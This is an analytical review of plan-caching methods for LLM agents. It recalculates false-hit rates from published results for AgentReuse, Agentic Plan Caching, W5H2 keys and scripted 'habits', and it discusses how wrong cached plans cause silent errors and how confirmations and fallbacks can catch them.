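Li and colleagues started from a false miss, in which a request for a ticket from Hefei to Beijing did not match one for a ticket from Changsha to Shanghai at a similarity threshold of 0.75. The different cities and dates had made the embeddings less similar.

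AgentReuse first runs the request through a small language model, a Chinese version of BERT, which marks the parameters and assigns the request an intent, a broad category such as "book", "play" or "query". If the request fits no known intent, the agent makes a new plan. Otherwise, AgentReuse deletes the parameters, so a ticket request becomes "Book a ticket from to". It embeds the remaining text and compares it only with stored requests that have the same intent. If the highest similarity score is at least 0.75, the agent reuses that stored request's plan with the new parameters.

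AgentReuse makes that last step possible by storing plans as structured lists that give each step's description, inputs, output and dependencies on earlier steps. In the ticket plan, the flight search takes an origin, a destination and the date worked out in step 1, so the software can put "Changsha", "Shanghai" and "tomorrow" in the right places. The whole lookup takes about 23 milliseconds, whereas making a plan with GPT-4 took 31.8 seconds on average.

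The design assumes that each request has one intent. Li and colleagues note that a driver may combine several, for example by asking the car to open one window, close another and start the wipers, and propose splitting such a request and looking up each part. They note that splitting fails when a condition and an action depend on each other, as when "If the indoor temperature exceeds 28 degrees" is followed by an instruction for the air conditioner.

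To test whole plans, Li and colleagues ran each of 20 requests five times with AgentReuse and five times with fresh planning. The responses matched in 93 of the 100 paired runs. The seven mismatches are not necessarily errors, since an agent that plans afresh can also respond differently to the same request, and nobody measured how often this agent did. The test covers only 20 distinct requests, and by the published procedure AgentReuse would have planned one of them afresh because it had no defined intent.

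### Counting AgentReuse's wrong matches

The larger test covered only the matching decision, on a public set of Chinese requests to personal assistants. AgentReuse reached a precision of 0.9931, which means 0.69% of its cache hits were false. It caught 95.13% of the reusable requests (a recall of 0.9513).

Those figures are high, but Li and colleagues do not report how often AgentReuse matched a request it should not have. That number can be worked out from their other figures, which include 2,464 correct reuses among 2,644 requests. (Their description of the data mentions 2,664 requests, but only 2,644 fits the published accuracy of 0.9459.) Dividing 2,464 by the precision gives 2,481 hits, and dividing it by the recall gives 2,590 reusable requests. Subtracting the 2,464 correct reuses from each total leaves 17 wrong reuses and 126 missed ones.

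| Calculated from the published figures | A stored plan fits | No stored plan fits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentReuse reuses a plan | 2,464 | 17 | 2,481 |
| AgentReuse plans afresh | 126 | 37 | 163 |
| Total | 2,590 | 54 | 2,644 |

By this calculation, about 54 requests needed a new plan, and AgentReuse reused a cached plan for about 17 of them, nearly a third. The false-hit rate stays below 1% only because almost every request in the test had a cached plan that fit.

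The same calculation works for the four other methods in the comparison. Two are AgentReuse with one part switched off. The other two are the matching methods of GPTCache, which embeds the whole request, and MeanCache, a response cache that compresses the embeddings before comparing them.

| Method (threshold 0.75; calculated counts) | Correct reuses, of 2,590 | Wrong reuses, of 54 |
|---|---|---|
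| AgentReuse | 2,464 | 17 |
| AgentReuse, parameters left in | 2,140 | 7 |
| AgentReuse, all intents searched | 2,479 | 36 |
| GPTCache's matching | 2,183 | 25 |
| MeanCache's matching | 1,167 | 1 |

Removing the parameters helped AgentReuse find 324 more plans that fitted, but it also produced ten more wrong matches. Li and colleagues do not list the wrong matches, but one could occur if one user asks to download a song, another asks to download an app, and the model marks both names as parameters. Both requests would then shrink to "Download" and match perfectly, although one needs a music service and the other an app store.

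Removing the parameters allows 324 more reuses but causes ten more errors, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the errors cost. At seven cents a plan, the extra reuses save about $23, and the errors cancel that saving if each costs more than about $2.30 to fix. Removing the parameters is well worth it for an assistant whose mistake is playing the wrong poem, but it may not be for one that books travel, unless reducing the user's waiting time matters a lot.

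Restricting the search to one intent did more to prevent wrong reuse. Without the restriction, AgentReuse gained 15 correct reuses but more than doubled its wrong ones, from 17 to 36. Li and colleagues describe the two versions as very close in performance, and their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.9718 with the restriction and 0.9712 without it. They present the restriction mainly as a way to speed up the search, though they mention that it also avoids some wrong matches. For an agent that takes actions, avoiding those matches may well be the restriction's main benefit.

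These results are based on 54 requests. If those were a random sample, the true share of wrong reuse among such requests could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 45%. They may also be atypical, because AgentReuse starts with an empty cache. Some of the 54 could be the first request of their kind, arriving when the cache contains only wrong plans.

The mix of requests is also unusual. About 98% of the test requests could reuse a plan, far above the 30% or so that Li and colleagues estimate for real traffic. Suppose 300 of 1,000 requests are reusable, and AgentReuse has the same error rates on reusable and non-reusable requests as it did in the test. It would then make about 285 correct reuses and 220 wrong ones, a false-hit rate of 44%. The real rate is probably lower, because many new requests would resemble nothing in the cache and score well below 0.75, but it can't be estimated from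 the published 0.69%.

Li and colleagues calculate that AgentReuse cut planning time by 93.12%, but this saving depends on the same mix of requests. If 30% of requests were reusable, correct reuse could cut planning time by at most about 30%. Their calculation also counts each wrong reuse as 31.8 seconds spent making a new plan, when in practice the agent would have run the wrong plan.

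## Matching requests by keyword, intent or structured key

AgentReuse made fewer wrong matches when it searched only stored requests with the same intent. Other caches replace similarity scores with exact matching. They reduce each request to a discrete key, such as a keyword or a pair of labels, and reuse a plan only if its key is identical. For example, "Check email from Alice" and "Any new mail from Bob?" might both get the key "retrieve email", while "Send email to Alice" gets "send email".

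Matching on a key removes the need for a similarity threshold, but a model or a set of rules still has to produce the key. Giving two different tasks the same key causes a false hit, and giving one task two keys causes a false miss. Keys also have to be specific enough to separate different tasks. Li and colleagues' intent "book" covers restaurants and meeting rooms as well as tickets, so AgentReuse then compares the rest of the wording.

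### Exact and looser keywords

Zhang and colleagues chose to match requests by keyword in Agentic Plan Caching because the similarity of whole requests can depend too much on details, such as a company's name, and too little on what the user wants done. A question about Costco's working capital ratio might match one about Costco's profit margin better than one about Best Buy's working capital ratio. In their comparison, keywords led to fewer false hits and fewer false misses than similarity across a range of thresholds.

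The prompt that produces the keyword does not list the keywords already in the cache, so GPT-4o-mini may describe the same goal in different words each time. The agent would then make a second plan for the same task.

A cache could avoid such misses by accepting similar keywords as well as identical ones. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the questions about company accounts, comparing keywords by their embeddings.

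| Match required between keywords | Hit rate | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 46% | 85.5% | $1.86 |
| Similarity above 0.80 | 54% | 83% | $1.15 |
| Similarity above 0.60 | 64% | 77% | $0.93 |

For every 100 questions, lowering the threshold to 0.80 added 8 hits and lost 2.5 correct answers. Lowering it further to 0.60 added another 10 hits and lost another 6 correct answers, so the extra matches got worse as the threshold fell.

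The looser matches seem to have caused most of this loss. The small planner handles every hit, so its mistakes could explain part of it, but accuracy did not fall when exact matching produced more hits. Enlarging the exact-match cache from 20 templates to 100 raised the hit rate from 28% to 46%, and accuracy stayed at about 85%.

Exact keyword matching seems to have caused few errors on this data. When Qwen-2.5-7B replaced Llama-3.1-8B as the small planner and the matching method stayed the same, the agent got 90% of the questions right, one point less than with no cache. So most of the 5.5 points lost with Llama-3.1-8B were probably due to how that model used the templates.

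Exact matching is also faster, but speed is a weaker reason to use it. In a cache of a million entries, an exact lookup took less than 0.1 milliseconds and a search for similar keywords took about 148 milliseconds. Both are shorter than the roughly 420 milliseconds GPT-4o-mini takes to write the keyword and the many seconds the large planner takes to make a plan.

### W5H2: a key made of an action and a target

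Basu replaces free keywords with a fixed scheme called W5H2, after the five Ws and two Hs of its fields.

| Field | What it holds | Use |
|---|---|---|
| What | The action | Part of the key |
| Where | The target, such as email or finance | Part of the key |
| Who | The person or thing concerned | Parameter |
| When | The time | Parameter |
| How Much | A constraint, such as an amount | Parameter |
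| Why | The purpose | In neither the key nor the listed parameters |
| How | The method | In neither the key nor the listed parameters |

"Check email from Alice" gets the key (retrieve_email, email), and the agent fills in "Alice" as a parameter when it runs the plan. "What's NVDA trading at?" gets (check_price, financial), with "NVDA" as the parameter. "Check NVDA price" should get the same key, and "send email" should get a different one from "check email". If the keys are right, the scheme handles both pairs correctly, which no single similarity threshold could.

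In the experiments, a classifier picks the action and target together from a fixed list of classes. Basu trains it with SetFit, a method that needs only a few labelled examples, here eight per class. SetFit adjusts a small embedding model so that requests of the same class lie close together and requests of different classes lie further apart. It then trains a classifier on the resulting vectors. The cache therefore still depends on embeddings, but these are trained to separate its classes. Each classification takes about 2 to 5 milliseconds.

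The classifier always picks a class from the fixed list. On 1,193 English requests to agents, sorted into 20 classes, the hit rate was 98.3%, which is the rate if only the first request in each class misses. Once each class has a stored plan, a misclassified request usually gets the wrong plan instead of a new one. Basu therefore also tests a confidence threshold below which the agent does not use the cache, which a later section covers.

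### Homogeneity and completeness

A good cache key separates requests with different intents and groups those with the same intent. Basu points out that clustering software is designed to do the same, and borrows two standard measures of how well it succeeds. Homogeneity, *h*, is 1 when each key holds only one intent, and completeness, *c*, is 1 when each intent has only one key.

h = 1 − H(Intent | Key) / H(Intent)

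c = 1 − H(Key | Intent) / H(Key)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a quantity *X* that takes each value *x* with probability p(*x*), H(*X*) = −Σ p(*x*) log₂ p(*x*). H(Intent | Key) is the uncertainty about a request's intent that remains for someone who knows its key. If it is zero, two requests with the same key always have the same intent.

Suppose an agent receives 16 requests: four to check email, four to send email, four to check a share price and four to play music. It caches the first plan it makes for each key. With one key per intent, it makes four plans and correctly serves the other 12 requests from the cache.

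Now suppose all the email requests share one key, and the first asks to check email. The agent makes only three plans, so the number of hits rises to 13. But the four requests to send email get the plan for checking it, so 4 of the 13 hits are false.

Homogeneity is below 1 because the key doesn't separate the two email intents. The four intents are equally common, so H(Intent) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. For the eight email requests, the key leaves two equally likely intents, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. For the other eight, it leaves none. The average is 0.5 bits, so *h* = 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Completeness is still 1, because each intent still has a single key.

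The opposite mistake is to split one intent across several keys. Suppose two users type "check email" and two type "read email", and the software gives each wording its own key. The agent makes five plans and has 11 hits, none of them false. H(Key | Intent) is 0.25 bits and H(Key) is 2.25 bits, so *c* = 1 − 0.25/2.25, or about 0.89.

| Key | Hits, of 16 requests | False hits | Homogeneity | Completeness |
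|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per intent | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Check and send email merged | 13 | 4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Check email split in two | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0.89 |

A developer who looked only at the hit rate would choose the merged key, the only one of the three that produces false hits.

Basu argues that a key can be consistent without being correct. If the software files every email request under the same wrong label, the cache still works as long as no other kind of request gets that label, so homogeneity matters as well as completeness.

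Homogeneity can also stay high when a key dangerously merges two intents, because it gives little weight to rare ones. Suppose that 240 of 1,000 requests ask to check email, 10 ask to delete emails, and the other 750 are split equally among three intents with their own keys. If checking and deleting share a key, homogeneity is still 0.97. If the first email request is a check, all 10 users who want to delete emails get the wrong plan. If the first is a deletion, the 240 users who only want to check their email get a deletion plan. Basu's design rule is to maximise completeness while keeping homogeneity above a chosen level. A level of 0.95 would allow this key.

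### How often the classifier picks the right key

Basu tested the classifier on four sets of requests, with eight training examples per class.

| Test set | Classes | Test requests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASSIVE (voice-assistant commands) | 8 | 1,102 | 91.1% |
| CLINC150 (varied requests) | 150 | 4,500 | 85.9% |
| BANKING77 (questions to a bank) | 77 | 3,080 | 77.9% |
| NyayaBench v2 (realistic agent requests) | 20 | 1,193 | 55.3% |

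These results depend more on how close the classes are in meaning than on how many there are. The set with 150 classes did better than those with 77 and 20. The banking questions include separate classes for topics as close as a card's arrival and its estimated delivery date.

More training data improves accuracy, which rose to 62.6% on the realistic requests with 16 examples per class instead of eight. On the eight MASSIVE classes, a larger classifier trained on 4,283 examples reached 97.3%.

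At 55.3% accuracy and a 98.3% hit rate, about 45% of hits would use the wrong class's plan. Accuracy also varied widely between classes. The classifier recognised 86.3% of requests to control a smart home but only 15.7% of requests to set a schedule. Without a way to abstain, this cache would be too unreliable for most actions.

A request is meant to get the same key in every language, so asking to check Alice's email in Hindi or Chinese should give the same key as asking in English. A multilingual version of the classifier, given only English training examples, got 44.5% of Hindi requests and 52% of Chinese requests right. Its accuracy averaged 37.7% over 30 languages.

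Basu also compared the classifier with an open language model of 20 billion parameters, which got 68.8% on the MASSIVE classes without examples and took 3.4 seconds per request. The figure of about 79% for the same model with four examples per class was estimated from other research, not measured. Stronger models would probably do better, but they would cost more to run than a small classifier.

Even the right class does not guarantee the right plan. Basu first gave the realistic requests 528 detailed labels and then merged these into the 20 classes, an average of about 26 per class. If the labels were equally common and evenly divided among the classes, a perfect classifier would have a homogeneity of 1 measured against the 20 classes, but only about 0.48 measured against the 528 labels. Many labels can presumably share a plan, so homogeneity measured against plans would lie somewhere in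 between. It would still be well below 1 if finding a recipe and getting directions, which share a class, need different tools.

### What happens without the action

A key that matches requests needing different actions can be worse than no cache. The template fingerprint had a hit rate of 69.3%, but only 48.1% of its hits were correct, so about 36% of all requests got the wrong tools. Basu attributes the errors to the similar templates for checking and sending email, but a strict comparison would distinguish them because one contains "check" and the other "send". The fingerprint in the test must have dropped more than the names, or accepted templates that were not identical. Basu still proposes trying a fingerprint before the trained classifiers, and expects it to handle about 30% of requests.

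In another experiment, Basu removed the action from the W5H2 key and kept only the target. Accuracy on MASSIVE rose from 90.1% to 92.7% because the task became easier. "Check email" and "send email" both count as "email", so confusing them no longer counts as an error. The agent could still send a message when the user wanted to read one.

The loss from dropping the action looks small on MASSIVE because only two of its eight classes merge, leaving seven. On the realistic requests, dropping the action reduces 20 classes to 13. Accuracy there barely changed, from 52.4% to 52.8%, but a score combining homogeneity and completeness fell from 0.603 to 0.452. Keeping only the action gave lower accuracy, 74.1% on MASSIVE and 42.8% on the realistic requests, because checking email and checking the weather then get the same label.

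Having both parts in the key does not help if the classifier misclassifies the request. Its accuracy was only 40% to 50% on requests written to confuse it. For example, it classified "Send the weather report to John" as a request to retrieve the weather. Basu considers this solvable by adding such requests to the training examples and retraining, which takes about 30 seconds. That should help with the confusing requests a developer has thought of, but users will write others.

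All these figures depend on one person's judgement of the realistic requests. Basu assigned all 528 labels and decided how to merge them, and no second annotator checked the choices. The study also ran no plans, so it does not show how many misclassified requests would have led an agent to take a wrong action. Some misclassifications might lead to a harmless search and others to a purchase.

### Conflicting results for keywords

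Basu reports that Agentic Plan Caching achieves only 0% to 12% on short commands. This appears to be a hit rate, since the study's cost estimate uses a 6% hit rate for the method. Zhang and colleagues report a 46% hit rate for the same method.

Basu's requests were very different from those of Zhang and colleagues. Basu's commands are typically three to eight words long, while many of Zhang and colleagues' questions about company accounts name a financial ratio and then define it. Basu says the figure is low partly because the method was designed for web navigation, where descriptions are richer. Zhang and colleagues mention web navigation as a use, but they tested the method on company accounts, tables, research papers, competition mathematics and general assistant tasks.

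The two studies also seem to have tested different software. Basu used a reimplementation, described as "APC-style keyword extraction", and says it failed because "NVDA price?" contains only two keywords, neither of which reliably identifies a plan. This reimplementation sounds like a program that picks words out of the request. The original system prompts GPT-4o-mini to describe the goal, so it could turn "NVDA price?" into "stock price lookup".

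The clustering results raise further doubts. Basu reports the same results for the reimplemented method as for random keys, with 1,102 different keys for 1,102 requests. With no repeated keys, there are no hits, homogeneity is automatically 1, and completeness is H(Intent)/H(Key) = 2.80/10.11, or 0.277, which matches the table. But the requests fall into only eight classes, so GPT-4o-mini would surely have repeated a keyword at least occasionally.

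Basu's view that keywords suit some requests poorly still has some support. GAIA is a set of general assistant tasks, ranging from questions about videos to sales calculations. Zhang and colleagues found that many of these tasks were too specific for their keywords to recur. Few of the initial plans came from the cache, and the agent saved money mainly by reusing plans when it had to replan partway through a task.

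Running the original prompt on Basu's commands would show how well it handles short requests. Until someone does this, the 0% to 12% result is weak evidence against Agentic Plan Caching. It is also no evidence that the method reuses wrong plans, because the main effect of rare cache hits is lost savings.

### Conditions and values that the key leaves out

Even a perfect classifier would give the same key to "export active users" and "export users active in the last 30 days", since both have the action "export" and the target "users". The 30-day limit would go into the When field as a parameter, which helps only if the stored plan has a step that uses it. A refund of $20 and one of $2,000 would also share a key, although only the larger one needs a manager's approval.

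Two requests can also have the same action and target but need different tools, such as "Pay this invoice by card" and "Pay this invoice by bank transfer." W5H2 records the payment method in its How field, which is not part of the key.

A developer could add more of the request to the key, as some other caches do. *ToolCaching* (2026) describes a cache for the results of tool calls, whose key contains the tool's name and the value of every argument. For a weather lookup, the key includes the city and the date. This makes sense for results, because the weather in New York can differ from the weather in Boston. Bindschaedler's records of database questions include filters and dates for the same reason. In a plan cache, however, a key that contained the city would force the agent to make a new plan for every city, even though the steps are the same.

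A plan's cache key needs to include only the values that change the plan's steps. A refund key could record whether the amount is above the approval limit instead of the amount itself. Refunds of $20 and $50, both below the limit, would then share a plan, and a $2,000 refund above it would get another. Someone has to know the limit and update the key when the company changes the limit.

Detailed keys work best once the agent has turned the request into a structured form. *SemanticALLI* (Chillara, Kline and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds marketing dashboards in two stages. A model first turns the request into a record of the metrics, filters and charts it needs, and a second stage writes the code for each chart. None of 500 real requests exactly repeated an earlier one, but exact matches on the structured record served 4,023 of 4,841 chart-writing steps (83.1%).

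This shows how much work repeats across differently worded requests, but Chillara and colleagues did not measure how many hits were wrong. The second stage looks for an exact match to the record from the first stage, which reused old records for 194 of the 500 requests based on similarity. If the first stage picked the wrong record, the second would retrieve a chart that exactly matched that wrong record.

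To reduce that risk, the first stage also checks for important terms. "Show DDA Revenue by channel" and "Show GA4 Revenue by channel" have a similarity of about 0.96, but the two metrics attribute revenue to marketing in incompatible ways. The system rejects the match because the metric names differ.

*SpecBox* (2026) also combines exact and approximate matching, but to reuse the results of tool calls. It requires the tool to be identical, then compares the rest of the call by similarity, because looser matching could merge requests with different tools, inputs or side effects. A plan cache cannot use this method directly, because the agent looks up a plan before it chooses its tools. Any tool name in the key would be a prediction from the user's words.

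Similarity matching is also still used to retrieve whole procedures. *CPU-ARC* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) turns a model's solution to a problem into a reusable program, retrieves it by cosine similarity and then extracts the new values. In tests on mathematics and science problems, between 91% and 96% of the answers were right when both the wording and the values changed. But every variant came from a problem whose program was already in the cache, and none was written to resemble a stored problem while needing a different program.

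When the system builds a program, a model also works out the range of valid values for each parameter. The published lookup procedure does not check new values against these ranges before running the program. In a plan cache, such a check could stop the $2,000 refund if the stored range ended at the $100 limit.

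## Adapting and running a plan after a wrong match

After a false hit, the agent still has to adapt the stored plan to the new request and run it. A model given both the plan and the request could detect that they don't match. Whether it does depends on its instructions, and detecting the mismatch only helps if the agent can still make a new plan.

### A wrong hit in Agentic Plan Caching

In Agentic Plan Caching, the small planner does all the planning after a cache hit, and the system cannot switch back to the large planner. The experiments limit the small planner's exchange with the actor to ten rounds.

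The prompt also discourages the small planner from departing from the template. Zhang and colleagues tell it to adapt the stored message while "maintaining the same inquiry structure", and to write "N/A" in the field for its reasoning. They give it no option to reply that the template does not fit.

In the earlier example, the user wants Best Buy's 2021 working capital ratio with inventories left out of current assets. If the request gets the usual keyword, the small planner follows the template. It requests only total current assets ($12,540 million) and total current liabilities ($10,521 million), divides the first by the second and answers 1.19. If inventories were $5,500 million (an invented figure), the right answer would be 7,040/10,521, or 0.67.

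The user would conclude from this result that Best Buy could cover its short-term debts without selling its inventory, when in this example it could not. Nothing in the run looks wrong, because both figures come from the balance sheet, the division is correct, and 1.19 is an ordinary value for such a ratio.

The small planner might catch the mistake, because its prompt includes the user's definition and it could request the inventories as well. Zhang and colleagues do not report testing such a case. After a cache miss, GPT-4o would have no template to follow and would probably request all three figures.

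The order of requests also matters. If the question that excludes inventories comes first, GPT-4o may answer it correctly and produce a cached template that subtracts inventories. The next user who wants the ordinary ratio gets the wrong formula.

### How a stored mistake repeats

A hit does not change the cache, so a flawed template stays as it is. When the cache is full, the software removes the template that has gone unused the longest, so a flawed template for a common request tends to stay in the cache.

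Studies of agent memory show that models follow stored examples closely. The agents in these studies retrieve records of earlier runs and read them as examples before acting. This is similar to using a plan cache, except that the agents still plan each task. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more a task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They also compared rules for deciding which runs to store, mostly using GPT-4o-mini.

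| Runs added to the memory | Questions about medical records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed set of examples) | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| All runs | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Runs that a language model approves | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Runs that agree with the known answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Storing every run gave worse results than storing none, though the difference was tiny for network attacks. Checking runs against known answers worked best, but an agent in real use seldom has those answers. Having a language model approve runs helped greatly with medical records, but on driving it still did worse than the fixed examples.

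Errors can also spread from one stored item to the next. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how a bad rule shapes an agent's runs, from which the agent then derives new bad rules. Deleting the first rule does not remove the others. They compared two versions of an agent that both kept records of their runs. The version that discarded its written guidance after one use had a higher success rate in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points.

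Agentic Plan Caching avoids this cycle because it makes templates only after misses, when the large planner has planned without a template. As a result, a hit never produces a better template.

Some systems check a procedure before they store it. In *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses*, the software runs each new program on several examples, and a second model judges whether the results match the expected ones. If too few match, the software tries to write a better program. However, it tests the program on the same examples it used to write it, so a program that works only for those examples can pass.

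Weber and Taneja found a similar weakness in their own check, which tests whether a template reproduces the runs it came from. The success rate was 100% with one recorded run and 90% with fifty, so the check was easiest to pass when there was the least evidence. Agentic Plan Caching makes each template from a single run.

### Accuracy on hits and on misses

Zhang and colleagues report that Agentic Plan Caching is about equally accurate on hits and misses, but their test of different cache sizes on the company-accounts questions suggests that hits lower accuracy.

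| Templates the cache can hold | Hit rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 92% |
| 10 | 13% | 88% |
| 20 | 28% | 85% |
| 50 | 45% | 86% |
| 100 | 46% | 85.5% |

Without a cache, the agent got 91% right. Suppose it is equally accurate on misses, since the large planner handles those in the same way. For the largest cache, the accuracy on hits, *a*, then follows from

0.46*a* + 0.54 × 0.91 = 0.855,

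which gives *a* = 0.79. If misses are 92% accurate instead, *a* is 0.78.

The true hit rate may be higher than 46%. Zhang and colleagues measured that rate on 100 questions, but the 85.5% accuracy must come from the full 200. The large planner cost 45% as much as it did when every request missed, so perhaps 55% of the 200 questions were hits. Accuracy on hits would then be about 81%.

The claim of equal accuracy could still be true if the missed questions were harder than average. This is plausible, because questions about routine ratios tend to recur more often than awkward ones. For hits and misses both to be 85.5% accurate, GPT-4o would have to score about 97% when planning the hit questions itself.

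Harder questions among the hits could explain the 79% score on them, but not the 5.5-point drop in overall accuracy, because that drop was measured on the same set of questions. If the cache does not affect misses, the whole drop comes from the 46% of questions that were hits, and accuracy on those questions fell by about 12 points.

Some of the gap may be due to chance, and much of the rest may be due to the small planner. With Qwen-2.5-7B as the small planner, the same calculation gives a loss of about 2 points on hits, compared with 15 for Llama-3.2-3B. Separating templates that were misused from those that did not fit would require examining the hits one by one.

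### Turning repeated tasks into habits

Weber and Taneja studied an agent that turns repeated tasks into scripts, which they call habits. Each skill keeps its original version, in which a model reasons through the task, alongside faster scripted versions. A guard decides whether a script may handle a request. If the guard rejects the request, the original version runs instead. No model checks the choice after the guard accepts a request.

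In the full design, a new script has to pass four checks:

- The agent can still run the version that would replace the script if it failed.
- The script keeps the existing safety rules.
- Its steps match those of the original version on recorded tasks.
- It does well enough in live use, and a person then approves it.

The experiments covered only part of this design, mainly the guard and the savings. The scripts were database queries with blanks for values such as names and dates.

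Scripts made the agent much more consistent. When Weber and Taneja asked each model the same 42 questions three times, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote an identical query all three times for 26 of them, and the other three models did so for 11 to 13. The scripted version received 456 requests five times each and chose the same template and values every time. Requiring identical text is a strict test for the models, because two differently worded queries can return the same result.

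A scripted request used 888 tokens, 14% to 56% fewer than the 1,032 to 1,998 used by the models. Creating each template took 7,691 tokens, so the scripts began to save tokens overall after 7 to 53 reuses, depending on the model they replaced.

The first guard looked for fixed phrases and matched none of 40 rewordings of known questions. This was wasteful but safe, because the original version could handle them all. Weber and Taneja then used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the guard, with a description of each template. It accepted 39 of the 40 rewordings, and one of those 39 (2.6%) got a wrong answer.

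The failed question was "In total, how many product-category support tickets have been resolved?" The guard chose the right template but filled in the category as "product-category" instead of "product". The query ran normally and returned 0 instead of the correct answer, 19.

Weber and Taneja also wrote 80 questions near the limits of what the templates could handle. The guard accepted 50, and 13 of those (26%) got wrong answers. The error rate was 4.2% on questions that fell between two similar templates, but 39.1% on questions with a value that resembled a category name or a word from a template.

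Both overall rates are percentages of the requests the guard accepted, and they include cases where the template was right but a value was wrong. The 95% intervals are wide, at 0.5% to 13.2% for the rewordings and 15.9% to 39.6% for the difficult questions. The rate for rewordings is the better guide to everyday use.

### Why these errors are silent and repeat exactly

A query with the wrong category runs as smoothly as one with the right category, and zero resolved tickets is a believable answer. Repeating the question won't expose the error, because a script makes the same mistake every time, whereas an agent that reasons afresh may give a different answer and so signal a problem. The script's only advantage here is that a developer who finds the error can reproduce it easily.

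The check that compares a script's steps with those of the original version would have missed 11 of the 13 errors on the difficult questions. It records which tools each version called and their argument schemas (the kinds of values each tool received), but not the values themselves. For the support tickets, both records would show a database query with a category as text, whether the category was "product" or "product-category", so no stricter setting could separate them.

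The check also requires consequential actions to match exactly, but a database lookup has none. In an email agent, this rule could catch a script that sends a message when it should only read one, but not a script that emails the wrong Alice, because the record leaves out values such as addresses.

Weber and Taneja propose extending the check with simple rules about values. For example, a rule that the category must exist in the database would have caught "product-category". These rules cannot catch a valid but wrong value, such as another customer's name.

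### Separating the choice of procedure from its values

Most of the guard's errors came from filling in values, so Weber and Taneja tested that step separately. They ran 76 questions in six set-ups, with 5 or 20 templates, for 456 decisions in total. When one model call both chose the template and filled in the values, it always chose the right template, but it gave 51 wrong answers because of errors in the values.

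Dates caused the most trouble. A template might select orders dated before a given end date. For a request about orders in March, that date should be 1 April, but the model supplied 31 March, so the query left out the last day of the month. The model got all 51 end dates of this kind wrong. Methods that had information about how the template would use the date got all 51 right.

A separate call to fill in the values raised accuracy from 0.888 to 0.952, at 43% of the cost. This call saw only the chosen template's blanks, without the descriptions of all the other templates. Weber and Taneja also tried fixed rules that looked up each value in the database and declined if there was no match. These rules reached 0.925 without a model call. Compared with the single call, they corrected 19 wrong answers, turned another 16 wrong answers into refusals and lost 2 right answers.

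When Weber and Taneja made a model choose from a list of 38 customers without the option to decline, it sometimes replaced the customer in the question with another real one. This was worse than letting the model write the name freely, because the result looked valid and nothing prompted the agent to stop.

The perfect choice of templates may not hold for a larger cache. In another test, with up to 30 templates, the guard still handled the questions it had templates for, but it sometimes accepted questions that no template could answer. This happened only when the cache held at least 20 templates and one of them resembled the question, in which case the guard accepted 18.8% of these unanswerable questions. Adding templates can therefore make an unchanged template unsafe, and the design does not include a step to recheck it.

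### Rejecting a template and planning again

*Flash-Fusion* (Patherya, Dhekne and Romero, 2025) describes a plan cache that has the large planner make a new plan if a reused one fails a check. The cache is for questions about sensor data, such as whether the northern half of a bus route is rougher than the southern half. It stores only the sequence of operations, which for this question is two splits, an average and a comparison. A small model fills in the details, such as which columns to use. Software then checks that the operations match the stored sequence, the columns exist and each step has the input it needs.

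Patherya and colleagues tested the agent on 60 questions, each in three wordings. It got 92.2% right with the cache and 93.9% without it, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. They report no false reuse, but the rewordings mainly tested whether the cache recognised questions that should match.

Falling back to the large planner matters most when the small model is weak. The cache served 95% of questions with Ministral-8B but only 51% with Llama-3.1-8B, the small planner in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments. The large planner handled the rest. A weak small model therefore mostly added time and expense in this system, while Agentic Plan Caching would have let the small model continue.

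These checks would not catch the Best Buy error, because the old formula uses total current assets, which is a real column of numbers. Patherya and colleagues leave checking a plan against the user's intent to future work, but their agent tells the user how it interpreted the question, including which column it used for "rougher". If an agent answered "1.19, from total current assets divided by total current liabilities", an attentive user could notice that it had ignored inventories.

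Agentic Plan Caching could let the small planner reject a template and pass the request to GPT-4o, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. The change to the algorithm would be small, but Llama-3.1-8B might often fail to recognise a bad template, so the option would be more useful with a stronger small planner.

An agent can also make a new plan when something unexpected happens during execution. *MeCo* (2026) describes a system for robot teams that reuses plans from similar tasks. If reuse does not produce a valid plan, a language model takes over from the failed step. Belcak and colleagues similarly send a request to the large model if no stored program matches or the matching program reports an error.

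This only helps when the failure is visible, unlike the silent ones that Ni and colleagues found. Continuing from the failed step also works only if the earlier steps were right. If the agent has already emailed the wrong customer, a new plan for the remaining steps does not undo that.

Templates in Agentic Plan Caching already describe the reply expected from the actor. The agent could compare this description with the actual reply and return to the large planner if they differ, but the published algorithm has no such step. The comparison could catch a missing figure, but not the Best Buy error, because there the actor's reply matches the description.

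Another approach is to check stored plans while the agent works. In *AgenticCache* (2026), agents in physical or simulated environments choose their next step from a cache while a language model reviews the choice in the background. The cache records how often the model confirms each step, so the agent can stop repeating bad ones. But the agent may act before the review is finished, which may be acceptable if a robot enters the wrong room but not if an agent makes a payment.

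Weber and Taneja suggest running the original version alongside the script on a sample of requests and comparing the results. They have not measured how many errors this would find. If 2.6% of accepted requests go wrong and the agent checks one in 20, it would find an error about once every 770 accepted requests, even if each comparison is perfect.

### Steps that cannot be undone

Before an irreversible step, the agent can make a new plan or ask the user to confirm. It could also reuse a stored plan for the initial searches, then have the large planner reread the original request before the agent books, pays for or deletes anything. The extra planning is a minor drawback compared with a wrong booking.

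A confirmation message should describe the action the agent is about to take. If a user asks to pause a subscription and the agent retrieves the plan for cancelling it, the user can catch the mistake from "Cancel your subscription?" but not from "Shall I go ahead with your request?" The message should also show values such as the recipient and amount, since the right plan with a wrong value can do as much harm as the wrong plan.

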